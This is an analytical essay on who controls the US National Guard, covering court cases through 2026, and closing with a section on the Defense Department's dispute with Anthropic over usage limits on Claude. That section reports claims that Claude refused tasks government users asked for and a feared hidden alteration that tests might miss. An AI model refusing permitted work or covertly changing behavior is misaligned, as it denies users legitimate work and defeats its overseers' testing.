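Supporters of these laws wanted the uniform force that the law of 1792 had failed to produce. Federal inspectors could now judge companies in Oregon and Georgia by the same standard, and a state that fell short risked losing federal money or recognition. Congress came closer to uniformity by paying volunteers than it had by making militia service compulsory.

Dual enlistment also let the government send complete units abroad under officers their soldiers knew, whereas the militia of 1812 had stopped at the Canadian border on the Niagara River. Lang's *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (1989) cites Defense Department testimony that the number of Guard and other reserve units training overseas rose from 117 in 1980 to 1,932 in 1985.

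Leider concedes that a power to create a part-time reserve might have calmed some of the fears of a large full-time army in 1787, because reservists live as civilians most of the time. But he thinks a reserve removes a limit that Madison relied on. In Federalist 46, Madison assumed that no country could support a standing army of more than about one in a hundred of its people. A government with a large reserve can expand its army quickly without paying for all those soldiers every year.

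Leider goes further and argues that Congress has no power to keep an army reserve. He defines a part-time army as a militia, whose officers the states must appoint. The obvious objection is that the Constitution sets no minimum term of service for soldiers, so if Congress can enlist a man for one year, it should also be able to enlist him for forty weekends. Leider answers that this assumes a part-time force is an army, which is the point in dispute, because Congress's army power covers only armies.

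He also points to George Mason's proposal in 1787 that Congress regulate a small part of the militia. If the army power had already allowed part-time federal soldiers, he argues, someone would have told Mason that the proposal was unnecessary. This is weaker evidence than what people in 1787 meant by the word "army", because Mason was talking about men who owed militia service by law, while members of a reserve can be volunteers, and because Madison's notes do not record everything delegates said.

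### How a state loses an officer

The procedure Congress adopted in 1933 survives, with some changes, in title 32 of the U.S. Code. Suppose the governor of Ohio wants a particular person as a captain in the Ohio Army National Guard, and the federal government does not.

1. The governor appoints the captain under Ohio law. The captain also needs federal recognition, which an official note in the U.S. Code describes as "necessary to membership as an officer".
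2. Some years later, federal officials come to doubt the captain's fitness. Under section 323, the U.S. Code's *Withdrawal of Federal recognition*, the secretary of the army may assign a board of higher-ranking officers to investigate. They can come from the regular army, from the Guard in its federal capacity, or from both.
3. The board finds against the captain and the president approves its findings. The federal government must then withdraw recognition.
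4. Section 324, the U.S. Code's *Discharge of officers; termination of appointment*, now requires the captain's discharge from the Guard. The official with the power to appoint the captain, here the governor, has to issue the certificate.
5. The governor refuses. Under section 108, the U.S. Code's *Forfeiture of Federal benefits*, the president may set a deadline. If Ohio misses it, the Ohio Guard loses federal money and other aid, "in whole or in part", as the president decides.

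Although the dispute concerns one captain, the last step could affect every Guardsman in Ohio, because the state could lose federal pay, training funds and equipment. Connecticut replaced its brigade's federal rations in 1814, but a modern state would find it much harder to replace all three.

Federal officials can also withdraw recognition without a fitness board, for example if an officer no longer meets the basic qualifications or the officer's unit loses its recognition.

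### Removal and loyalty

Leider argues that this procedure defeats the purpose of state appointment, which was to have officers who owed nothing to federal leaders. He relies on two Supreme Court decisions about civilian officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court treated the power to remove an officer as part of the power to appoint one. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it held that Congress could not keep the power to remove an official who carries out the laws. The Court reasoned that an official must fear and obey whoever can remove him, even if someone else appointed him. If that is right, Leider says, a Guard captain has to obey federal officials even when he is not in federal service.

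The argument is persuasive about what the states have lost. Under the 1916 Act, a governor could save an officer by rejecting a board's findings. Since 1933, a governor has been able to do so only by risking the state's federal aid. Besides its influence over removal, the federal government pays for an officer's training and examines him for promotion, so a captain who hopes to become a colonel has to satisfy both governments.

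But the federal government can only veto appointments. The president cannot make someone a captain in the Ohio Guard unless the governor appoints that person. Section 324 also lets a state end an officer's appointment under its own laws, so a captain has reason to fear the governor as well. The Heritage Foundation's description of federal control over appointments as "nearly plenary" therefore goes too far, because an officer needs the approval of both governments.

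Fitness boards also give Guard officers some protection. Under the 1933 Act, the president could discharge an ordinary reserve officer at any time and for any reason, but a Guard officer whose fitness was in doubt was entitled to a board. A president who wanted to punish a captain for siding with a governor would have to find senior officers willing to call the captain unfit. This is a real obstacle, but the states don't control it, because federal officials choose the board and may fill it entirely with regular officers.

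Leider argues about what the law permits and does not rely on examples of officers who lost recognition for being loyal to their states. The threat of losing recognition may be enough to make an officer cautious, but it is also possible that most Guard officers rarely think about it. The statutes cannot show which is more common.

Dual enlistment also weakens the states' hold on their officers even when no officer is removed. A state may appoint a colonel and then lose him to a federal mission abroad because he is also an army reservist. Leider thinks this breaks the Constitution's promise to leave militia officers available to their states except for the three purposes in clause 15.

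### Money that a state may decline

The main reply to Leider is that states choose to accept these terms. Federal recognition is a condition of receiving federal money and equipment, and no state has a right to either. A state that wants complete control over its officers can pay for its own militia.

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a similar bargain. Congress had threatened to withhold five percent of a state's highway funds unless the state set its drinking age at 21. The Court said such conditions must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the program they fund, and not conflict with another part of the Constitution. Leider accepts that the Guard's conditions pass the first three tests but argues that they fail the last, because the Constitution reserves the appointment of militia officers to the states.

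He compares this power with a state's power to choose presidential electors. Congress surely could not pay a state for control over its electors, because the states' choice of electors is part of how the Constitution limits federal power. The comparison is a good one if state appointment was meant to protect citizens, as Hamilton and Madison had presented it, because a governor should not be able to sell a protection that belongs to the public.

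The comparison is weaker if federal recognition only sets standards for the job. Congress has the power to organize the militia, and requiring captains to be healthy and know their work looks more like organizing than choosing them. On this view, the 1916 examination is easy to defend, but the president's power since 1933 to have a sitting officer removed is harder to defend because it lets the federal government overrule a choice the state has already made.

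Leider also argues that the states have no real choice about taking federal money. In a 2012 case about the Medicaid health program, the Supreme Court held that a condition on federal funding can be severe enough to amount to compulsion. Leider points out that the federal military budget was approaching $700 billion when he wrote, and that states can tax only what their residents have left after federal taxes. No other government will lend the states an equivalent force.

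The total military budget is a poor measure of what a state would have to spend, since states do not need bombers or submarines. The cost of a state force big enough for floods and riots would be more useful, but Leider does not give it. Still, section 108 lets the president withhold all of a state's Guard aid over a single officer, a far harsher threat than the loss of five percent of highway funds. The 1916 Act also barred states from keeping troops other than the Guard in peacetime, apart from police. Congress later allowed them to keep separate defense forces at their own expense.

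No state has tested the argument about officers in the Supreme Court. The Court accepted the system as a whole in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990). Minnesota's governor had challenged a law that stopped governors from blocking Guard training abroad over objections to its location or purpose, but the state did not dispute dual enlistment itself. Lang notes that the law's sponsor, Representative Sonny Montgomery of Mississippi, was a retired Guard general and the main spokesman in Congress for the Guard's lobby.

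## Who may train and punish the National Guard, 2021 to 2026

*Perpich* was about whether the federal government could train Guardsmen abroad. The main disputes since 2021, starting with one over a vaccine, have been about the Guard at home.

Who may train and punish a Guardsman depends largely on the kind of duty. *Abbott v. Biden*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the vaccine case, distinguishes three kinds. On Title 10 duty, named for a part of the U.S. Code, the federal government pays and commands. On state active duty, the state does both. In Title 32 status, the governor commands, but the federal government pays and writes the rules. Guardsmen are normally in Title 32 status for their regular drills and annual camp, so it is the closest thing left to the militia of clause 16.

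A president can also use Title 32 for his own missions if governors agree. According to Democracy Docket, President Trump brought Guardsmen from other states to Washington, D.C., in 2025, citing violent crime. Their governors had lent them under Title 32, so they patrolled the capital while formally remaining under those governors' command. This gives the president a legal advantage because the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally bars federal troops from civilian law enforcement, does not cover Guardsmen under a governor's command.

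### The vaccine order

On 24 August 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered members of the armed forces, including the Guard, to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The next day Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered that no governmental body in the state could compel anyone to take the vaccine, and he later confirmed that his order covered the Texas Guard.

Medical requirements were not new. In *Abbott v. Biden*, the Eastern District of Texas traced them to 1777, when Washington had the Continental Army inoculated against smallpox. For decades the military had required at least nine immunizations, including for Guardsmen.

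In November Austin made the vaccine a condition of Title 32 duty. A Guardsman who refused it could not drill or receive federal pay, and faced discharge from the federally recognized Guard. Abbott told Austin that Texas officials would not enforce the condition, and that Guardsmen who suffered for refusing would "have only President Biden and his Administration to blame". Abbott sued in January 2022, and Governor Mike Dunleavy of Alaska soon joined him.

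Texas conceded at the start that the president could make vaccination a standard for the Guard, under Congress's power to prescribe discipline, and that he could withhold federal money from a state that failed to comply. Its constitutional objection was to federal officials acting against individual Guardsmen. Texas called this punishment, and therefore a form of governing. The Constitution lets the federal government govern militiamen only when they are in federal service.

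A federal court in Oklahoma had already ruled for the government in a similar case, *Oklahoma v. Biden*, in December 2021. The court wrote that a state that found the federal standards "too tight a fit" could set up and pay for its own force. In June 2022, Judge Campbell Barker of the Eastern District of Texas quoted this with approval and refused to block the vaccine order.

Barker began with section 108, under which a state that breaks federal rules can lose its Guard's federal aid "in whole or in part". He reasoned that a state's Guard is made up of its members, so refusing to pay some of them withholds part of that aid. Texas objected that section 108 covers failures by a state, not by a soldier. Barker replied that if only a formal act of the legislature counted as a state's failure, a state could do nothing while every Guardsman ignored the rule. He could find no logical stopping point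 short of counting what each member did.

An order from the governor is a fairly obvious stopping point, but it would not have helped Texas, because Abbott had given one.

On the constitutional question, Barker held that the federal government was setting conditions on its funding, not governing Guardsmen. Both sides agreed that no federal official could imprison a Guardsman for refusing the vaccine while he was outside federal service. A Guardsman who lost his place could still serve in Texas's state defense force, which the vaccine order did not cover. Congress allows each state to keep such a force at its own expense as a separate part of the militia.

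Governors have the most control over state defense forces. The state chooses the officers, decides what to teach, and punishes whom it likes, and federal law forbids the president to call a defense force into the armed forces as a unit. Alaska has such a force, and so does Texas, where it is called the Texas State Guard. But these forces are usually small and have little of the equipment that the federal government gives the National Guard. A fighter pilot whom the Texas Air National Guard turned away probably couldn't fly fighters in the Texas State Guard. Barker's alternative protects a state's legal right to run its own force, but many Guardsmen would still lose the jobs they had trained for.

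### The Fifth Circuit's answer

Abbott appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. While the judges were considering the case, Congress ordered Austin to withdraw the vaccine requirement, and he did so in January 2023. The court still ruled on the case, finding that the government had kept open the option of punishing Guardsmen who, while the requirement was in force, had refused the vaccine without asking for an exemption.

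In the Fifth Circuit's *Abbott v. Biden* (2023), Judge Andrew Oldham distinguished setting a standard from enforcing it. Congress adopted Steuben's drill rules for the whole militia in 1792, he wrote, but "the States alone" could carry them out and punish men who fell short. He reasoned the same way that the president could require the COVID-19 vaccine, but only Texas could punish a Guardsman outside federal service who refused it. His view is close to Madison's reading of "disciplining" in August 1787 and contrary to Rufus King's.

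Some accounts misstate the ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, for example, summarizes it as a decision that the vaccine was not a readiness standard at all, but Oldham treated the parties as agreeing that the president had the power to impose the vaccine requirement.

Texas challenged four of the five consequences the government had threatened. According to a letter to Congress from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), the court ruled out those four for Guardsmen outside federal service: discharge from the Guard, exclusion from drills, loss of federal pay, and court-martial.

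Some of these four are worse for the states than others. A federal court-martial of a Guardsman at home is plainly governing, and it is what Mason and Henry feared in 1788. Discharge is also hard to defend, because it removes a soldier from a force that his governor commands. Withholding pay is easier to defend. The money is federal, and Barker had a good point that a government does not put anyone under military law by declining to pay for service below its standard. The Fifth Circuit's ruling would be more persuasive if it had treated the loss of pay separately.

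Under Texas's position, the president could stop the pay of the entire Texas Guard because some members had refused a vaccine, but oddly could not stop the pay of one sergeant who had refused it. The reason is that the governor must choose between the money and the sergeant when the federal government threatens the whole state, but has no say when it acts against the sergeant directly. However, few presidents would shut down a state's Guard over a few hundred vaccinations, so if that were the only penalty, federal standards could go unenforced, much as the drill rules did after 1792.

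### The Justice Department and dual enlistment

Solicitor General Elizabeth Prelogar, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, wrote the Justice Department's letter in September 2023. She objected to the court expressing any view on the Constitution after Austin had withdrawn the requirement. She also argued that the government has power over Guardsmen because dual enlistment makes each of them a federal reservist too. In her view, the military may set standards for its own reservists and discharge those who fail to meet them, whether or not it has called them up.

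This argument is strong for the federal reserve but weaker for the state's Guard, because nobody can belong to the federally recognized Guard without also belonging to the reserve. When the federal government dismisses a reservist, the governor loses a soldier too. Leider makes the same complaint about officers who lose federal recognition, and the Fifth Circuit's reasoning should protect them at least as well as it protects privates, since the Constitution expressly reserves their appointment to the states. If so, the procedure Congress created in 1933 for removing unfit officers is open to challenge. Prelogar seems to have seen the risk. She wrote that it was "not clear" the court had decided whether the statutes on recognition and discharge were constitutional. The court had called the government's reading of them doubtful, and then said that, whatever the statutes meant, the Constitution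 forbade bypassing the states.

The Justice Department did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The vaccine rule was gone, and no court had issued an order against the government. Prelogar said the department would defend similar measures in future and challenge the ruling if necessary.

After the lawsuit went back to Barker, the government told Texas and Alaska that it would not enforce the old requirement, even retroactively. In January 2024 Barker dismissed the case but left the states free to sue again. The Fifth Circuit had decided only that Texas was likely to win. For now, a Guardsman's protection from federal discipline may depend on which state he serves, because the Fifth Circuit's opinion still binds federal trial judges in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, while a judge in Oklahoma can follow the earlier decision there.

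### Training for riots

In August 2025 Trump ordered the secretary of defense to have Guardsmen in every state trained and available to deal with civil disturbances. A National Guard Bureau memo of 8 October, which The Guardian obtained, required most states to prepare 500 Guardsmen and smaller states to prepare fewer, for a total of 23,500, by 1 January 2026. The Bureau would supply each state with 100 sets of crowd-control equipment and two full-time trainers, and the states would report their progress every month. The Guardsmen were to practice with shields, batons and pepper spray.

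One of the memos on carrying out the order had the National Guard Bureau train the force, and another left the training to the states.

The text of clause 16 better supports the second memo. The federal government may require 500 Guardsmen in Ohio to know how to hold a line of shields, but the Constitution reserves to Ohio the authority to train them. In practice the division is less clear, because the army has long assigned its own instructors to the Guard. Two federal trainers who help a state's officers run a course probably fit within that tradition. If the Bureau designed and taught the course and the state supplied only the students, the states would keep very little of the power that seven delegations voted to reserve to them.

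Who decides the content of training may matter more than who teaches it. A part-time Guardsman trains for about 39 days a year, so each day spent on crowd control leaves less time for floods, wildfires or combat. Over a few years the choice of subjects determines what a company is good at, and officials are likely to use it accordingly. A governor who appointed the company's captain cannot make up for missing flood training once a river floods. This is close to Elbridge Gerry's old complaint about drill-sergeants.

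There is also a good case for a common standard. If a president or a group of governors sends Guardsmen from several states to one city, they need the same rules about when to use force, just as General Pinckney wanted militias that could fight together. Badly prepared troops are also dangerous to the crowds they face. In 1970 Ohio Guardsmen under their governor's command, carrying loaded rifles, shot and killed four students during a protest at Kent State University. More practice with shields and less reliance on rifles might have saved those students. Nor does training 500 people to control a crowd commit anyone to sending them.

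Courts are unlikely to settle how much riot training is too much. After the Kent State shootings, students asked federal judges to supervise the Ohio Guard's training, and the Supreme Court refused in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973). The justices found it "difficult to conceive" of a subject on which courts were less competent, and left the training to officials who answer to voters. Barker quoted the decision when he declined to second-guess the vaccine order.

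A governor who dislikes the course can therefore resist it mostly by political means. In the Fifth Circuit's states, federal officials could not punish a Guardsman who stayed away, but the president could still threaten to withhold the state's federal money under section 108. While the force remains in Title 32 status, the governor decides whether to use it. The governor loses that control if the president can call the same 500 people into federal service over the governor's objection, as he had already done with Guard members in California.

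### Orders "through the governors"

On 7 June 2025, after protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, Trump authorized a federal call-up of the Guard. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Newsom v. Trump* recounts that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, placed 2,000 California Guardsmen under a federal commander for 60 days. Two days later he called up 2,000 more. Governor Gavin Newsom had not agreed to either call-up.

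The president relied on section 12406 of title 10, which allows a call-up when there is an invasion or the danger of one, when there is a rebellion or the danger of one, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. Under the section, quoted by the law professor Jonathan Turley (2025), orders for these purposes "shall be issued through the governors of the States". The militia act of 1795 had let a president write directly to militia officers. No president had used section 12406 over a governor's objection before, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*.

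Newsom argued that the sentence about governors required his consent. The administration had sent its order to California's adjutant general, the officer who runs the state's Guard day to day, and he passed it on. Judge Charles Breyer of the federal court in San Francisco sided with the state on 12 June. According to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit allows Trump to keep control of National Guard in LA*, he found that the president had not followed the procedure that Congress required. He ordered the Guard returned to Newsom, but a few hours later the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, put that order on hold.

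A week later three appeals judges explained why. According to the court staff's summary in the Ninth Circuit's *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), Breyer had found that none of the three situations existed and that the order had not gone through the governor. The judges disagreed with him on the second point. Democracy Docket's *Appeals Court Upholds Trump’s Control of California National Guard* reports their reasoning that, because California law authorizes the adjutant general to "issue all orders in the name of the Governor", an order sent to the adjutant general had gone through Newsom. They read the requirement to go through the governor as giving him no veto. They added, as Missoula Current reported, that a mistake in procedure would not have justified blocking the call-up itself.

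The judges were probably right that the sentence gives governors no veto. "Through" describes a route, and Congress could have written "with the consent of" if it had wanted to require consent. A veto would also have revived the power that the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut claimed in 1812. But the judges came close to making the sentence pointless, because under their reading a president can satisfy it by writing to the governor's subordinate and loses nothing if he fails to do even that.

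Under a weaker reading, the governor would have to sign the order, and so would learn of it before the troops move, could tell the president what local police can handle, and could go to court the same day. California could arguably get some of this by changing its own law to bar the adjutant general from issuing a federal call without the governor's signature. The governor would still have no right to refuse, and the June ruling suggests that judges would not stop the call-up if he did.

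It would have surprised Hamilton that the adjutant general, who held a state office under a governor who opposed the call-up, carried out the federal order. General Lusk, who sided with his governor at New London in 1814, had a state major general above him and a state that could feed his men. A modern adjutant general depends on federal money for nearly everything his force does. The adjutant general in this case may also have believed the order was lawful, and the appeals court's ruling supported him for the next six months.

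### Whose judgment of the emergency?

California did much better on the conditions for a call-up, though it took a long time. In June 2025 the appeals judges relied heavily on *Martin v. Mott*, in which the Supreme Court had let the president judge whether there was an emergency. They said courts could review a president's decision to some extent, but they would uphold it if it was "a colorable assessment of the facts and law within a 'range of honest judgment'". They thought Trump had probably met that test on the third condition, his inability to execute the laws.

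Some of their colleagues thought this was too generous. In October the Ninth Circuit declined to reconsider the ruling with a larger panel, and Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that it should have. In December a judge in a parallel case from Oregon published a statement urging the court to rethink the standard (Ninth Circuit, 2025). He wrote that the framers debated the Militia Clauses together with Article IV, which has the federal government wait for a state's request before protecting it from domestic violence. He argued that judges should therefore not defer so readily to a president who sends the Guard into a state that objects.

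This history is helpful where a president says that he is fighting ordinary crime, because Article IV calls for a request from the state in that kind of case. It is less helpful where protesters obstruct federal officers, because Clause 15 separately allows the militia to execute federal law and doesn't mention a request. The administration described Los Angeles as the second kind of case.

The Supreme Court reasoned differently in *Trump v. Illinois*. In October 2025 Trump had called up 300 Illinois Guardsmen over their governor's objection and also sent Texas Guardsmen to the Chicago area. On 23 December the justices refused, six to three, to let the deployment go ahead while the case continued. They concluded that "regular forces" in section 12406 probably means the regular military, not federal police as the government maintained. On that reading, a president can use the third condition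 only if the military could not execute the laws, and the justices thought the condition applied only where the military may legally execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids that, and the government had not identified any law that allowed it in Illinois.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but pointed out that a president who finds it hard to call up the Guard may instead send regular troops to protect federal property. Mason similarly feared that trouble with the militia would become an excuse for relying on the army.

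A president who meets resistance in one state can find soldiers in another, as the Texans in Illinois showed, and the ruling did not address this problem. Governor Abbott, who had won the vaccine case by insisting that the president could not govern Texas Guardsmen at home, publicly authorized Trump to use them in another state. Madison assumed in Federalist 46 that federal encroachment would alarm all the states together, but in 2025 the governors divided largely by party.

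The California call-up ended soon after the Illinois decision. Breyer had ordered an end to it on 10 December, still under the June ruling, whose deferential standard the Northern District of California (2025) order acknowledges he had to apply. States United's *National Guard Deployment Litigation* records that troops left Los Angeles on 15 December, while the appeals court allowed the federal government to keep control of them. After *Trump v. Illinois* the administration stopped opposing their return, and on 31 December the last 300 went back to Newsom's command after almost seven months under federal control.

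The administration then tried to end the cases. On 27 January it moved to dismiss its own appeals in the Oregon case, as Chief Judge Murguia (2026) noted in *State of Oregon v. Trump*. In the California case, the Ninth Circuit had asked both sides whether there was still anything to decide and how the Illinois ruling affected it. The court refused to let the Justice Department drop that appeal, according to Moore (2026) in *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*. If it had agreed, the June 2025 opinion might have remained its final opinion on the subject.

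The Ninth Circuit ruled against the president on 23 October 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reports that a majority of a split court upheld the lower court's order and found a violation of the separation of powers. The government had also claimed that there was a rebellion in Los Angeles. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (California Governors Office, 2026) quotes the court's holding that this claim was not "a colorable assessment" within the range of honest judgment. The court applied the same test as in June 2025, but this time found that the president had not met it.

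The law professor Ilya Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, welcomes the ruling's narrow definition of rebellion and limited deference, but notes that it had little immediate effect because the troops had gone home months before. In future disputes, a governor can tell a trial judge in the western states that a president's claim of rebellion needs some basis in fact. But the ruling came sixteen months after the call-up, and one that late does little to help a governor who needs his Guard during a fire season.

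### What Congress could change

Only one of these rulings puts a limit on the federal government that Congress could not remove by passing a law.

| Decision | What it rests on | What Congress could do by statute |
|---|---|---|
| *Abbott v. Biden*, trial court (2022): federal officials may withhold pay and recognition from individuals | Section 108 and Congress's spending power | Take the penalty away |
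| *Abbott v. Biden*, appeal (2023): only states may punish Guardsmen outside federal service | The Militia Clauses | Nothing directly; it could put more conditions on money for the states |
| *Newsom v. Trump* (June 2025): an order sent to the adjutant general goes "through" the governor | Section 12406, read with California law | Require the governor's signature or consent, or drop the sentence |
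| *Trump v. Illinois* (December 2025): "regular forces" probably means the military | Section 12406 | Redefine the term |
| *Newsom v. Trump* (October 2026): the claim of rebellion was not a colorable one | Section 12406, and the separation of powers | Widen the conditions, within the three purposes in clause 15 |

The October 2026 decision held that the president violated the separation of powers by going beyond what Congress had authorized. The violation therefore depended on the limits Congress had set, and the same act could be lawful if Congress authorized more.

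A president may not need a new law. The Insurrection Act, an older group of statutes, lets him use both the militia and the regular army when he considers that unlawful obstruction or rebellion has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Its main provision on enforcing federal law does not mention sending orders through governors. The June 2025 and October 2026 rulings both concerned section 12406, so judges would have to decide separately how far to trust a president who invoked the Insurrection Act. Braver (2026) argues in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* that judges cannot do this properly without studying how Congress wrote and amended the Act.

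McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, wants Congress to replace the current collection of laws with a single statute with enforceable limits and judicial review. Such a statute would help a governor more than a better-worded rule about the route an order must take, because California won its argument about the conditions but lost its argument about the route.

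Congress could go further and require a governor's consent before the president takes a state's Guard into federal service, but the history of the Insurrection Act is a reason for caution. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus used the Arkansas Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school, in defiance of a federal court. President Eisenhower sent in the army and took the Guard into federal service, and Guardsmen who had turned the students away were soon under orders to protect them. If Eisenhower had needed Faubus's consent, Faubus could have stopped him from taking control of the Guard.

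## Who sets the rules for military AI and who commands it, 2023 to 2026

The state and federal governments share control of the National Guard. Control of the AI that US forces use is also shared, but one party is a private company. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sets policy on autonomous weapons, and military commanders give the orders. The company that builds an AI model decides how to train it and may try to limit its use by contract. In 2026 such limits led to lawsuits between the department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

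### The policy on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's main rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

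The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington research institute's essay on the 2012 version, notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department policy. The 2023 version kept this approach. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, so the officials who review each proposal have a good deal of discretion.

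Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need senior approval twice, on top of the testing that all weapons go through:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the plan. They check that people will be able to exercise judgment over the weapon, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander set.
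2. Before the weapon reaches the troops, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman review it again. By then there should be test results from realistic conditions, and training for the operators.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as those that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense found that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits.

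Every official in this process answers to the secretary of defense, so the department can rewrite the policy without consent from outside the executive branch. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, which leaves the 2023 text in force.

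The update could matter a great deal because the directive covers weapon systems, and a general-purpose AI model is not one. A model that never went through the senior review might pick out a target in drone footage and recommend a strike, leaving a person only to press the button. CSIS proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* instead proposes tightening the existing definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

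### What the developer controls

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution. This is a model specification, which states how an AI model is meant to behave and is used to train and test it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Anthropic has also blocked certain tasks, including help with making biological or nuclear weapons.

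The company's other means of control is a usage policy, which customers accept by contract. The military version was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

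Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two prohibitions. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. To change Claude's behavior, it would have had to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would have tested before approving. Anthropic could therefore influence an operation only through how it had already trained the model.

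The evidence that this training obstructed government work is limited. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit says that Claude's restrictions stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. The government repeatedly cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how the models built for national security users would behave.

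### The dispute over two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department wanted to add it to GenAI.mil, a department AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording be added to all of the department's contracts for AI services.

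Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept these terms.

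Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would exclude it as a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to meet national security needs, to obtain Claude without restrictions. It is hard to reconcile treating Anthropic as a danger with treating it as essential.

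Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In March his department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

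### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, and had punished the company without giving it a proper chance to respond. The first statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The statute also gave Hegseth no authority to cut the company off from contractors' unrelated business.

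By then the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had a hidden way into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin also noted that the department's negotiator had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to disrupt its use, which makes it easier to apply to an American company. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract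 term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's action "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*).

The judges also considered different models. Lin concentrated on those the department already had, which Anthropic could not change. Katsas said at the hearing that the department would soon need a newer one, because AI in three months "will be totally different from the AI of today". He was right that a developer has the most influence over its next model. But the department tests each model before using it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record explaining why tests would miss a hidden change. Tests should catch a model that openly refuses ordinary tasks, though they might miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances.

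For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was likely to appeal Lin's decision.

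### May a supplier limit lawful orders?

The main argument for the department is that military decisions should be made by officials who answer to voters. Voters choose the president, who chooses the secretary of defense. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority as saying that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. A company that forbids a use the law allows makes a decision that Congress and the president left to the military.

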